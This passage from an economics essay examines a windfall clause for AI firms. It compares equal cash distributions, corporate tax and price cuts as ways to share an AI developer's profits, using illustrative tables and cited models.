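A windfall clause would return only a small part of most countries' payments. The signatory in the earlier example makes a profit of $5 trillion on revenue of $25 trillion and gives away $488 billion, about a tenth of that profit. Suppose the distributor pays everyone in the world the same amount, and two countries each have 1% of the world's people.

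| Country's share of AI purchases | Pays for AI | Profit included in that | Receives from the distributor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $250 billion | $50 billion | $4.9 billion |
| 0.1% | $25 billion | $5 billion | $4.9 billion |

The country that buys little AI gets back nearly all the profit the firm makes there, while the country that uses AI heavily gets back a tenth. Equal payments would therefore help the poorest countries a lot and a middle-income country that uses AI heavily very little. If the distributor spent all the money in the signatory's home country, neither country would get anything.

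Corporate tax helps them even less. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that taxes mainly benefit the citizens of the country that collects the tax. If the signatory were American and all its profit were taxable in the US, the government would collect about $960 billion, nearly twice what the distributor would receive.

Money that does come back can raise some local prices. In Athey and Scott Morton's model, higher national income raises the price of things a country can't import, such as childcare and haircuts. The Kenyan results suggest that these price increases are modest where people are short of work, and workers who have lost their jobs to AI could presumably provide some of the extra services.

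Payments also don't make AI cheaper or bring back the firms that the access fee drove out of business. Athey and Scott Morton conclude that AI makes people in general better off only if its price falls along with its costs and displaced workers find productive work elsewhere. Their deliberately simple model has a single AI supplier and no competition from open-weight models, so it probably overstates the harm in today's market. But a firm that earned more than 1% of gross world product might be much more like that monopolist than today's AI firms are.

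### Giving money or charging less

A firm that wanted to share its gains could cut its prices instead. In the running example, customers who buy 50 units at $7 get a surplus of $125, meaning they would have paid up to $125 more in total. The table compares ways of sharing the firm's $250 profit, before any fixed costs.

| What the firm does | Price | Firm keeps | Buyers' surplus | Given away | Total |
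|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps all its profit | $7.00 | $250 | $125 | $0 | $375 |
| Gives away 20% of its profit | $7.00 | $200 | $125 | $50 | $375 |
| Gives away all its profit | $7.00 | $0 | $125 | $250 | $375 |
| Cuts its price until it has lost $50 | $4.76 | $200 | $262 | $0 | $462 |
| Charges only its marginal cost | $2.00 | $0 | $500 | $0 | $500 |

Giving profit away moves money around but leaves the total at $375. The other $125 is lost because, at a price of $7, customers don't buy 50 units that they value at more than the $2 each costs to supply. Donations don't restore those sales, even if the firm gives all its profit to its own customers.

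For the same $50, the price cut is worth $137 to buyers, or $2.74 for every dollar the firm gives up. The first few cents of the cut give buyers even more per dollar. Cutting the price from $7 to $6.90 costs the firm 10 cents a day and benefits buyers by about $5.

But a price of $2 would leave nothing to pay for training models. If training and other fixed costs came to $200 a day, the firm would lose money at any price below $4.76. Lower prices also do little good when the firm has no capacity to serve more customers. And a large developer that sold at cost might drive out rivals, then raise its prices.

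The strongest reason to prefer cash is that the people who most need help may not be the people who buy AI. A translator who has lost all their work gains little from cheaper tokens. Economists often assume that an extra dollar is worth ten times as much to someone with a tenth of the income. If so, giving $50 to people with a tenth of the AI buyers' income does as much good as giving the buyers $500, and the $137 price cut looks like the worse choice. If the recipients have half the buyers' income, the price cut does more good.

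A contract could in principle let signatories count price cuts towards what they owe, but I would expect that to fail in practice.
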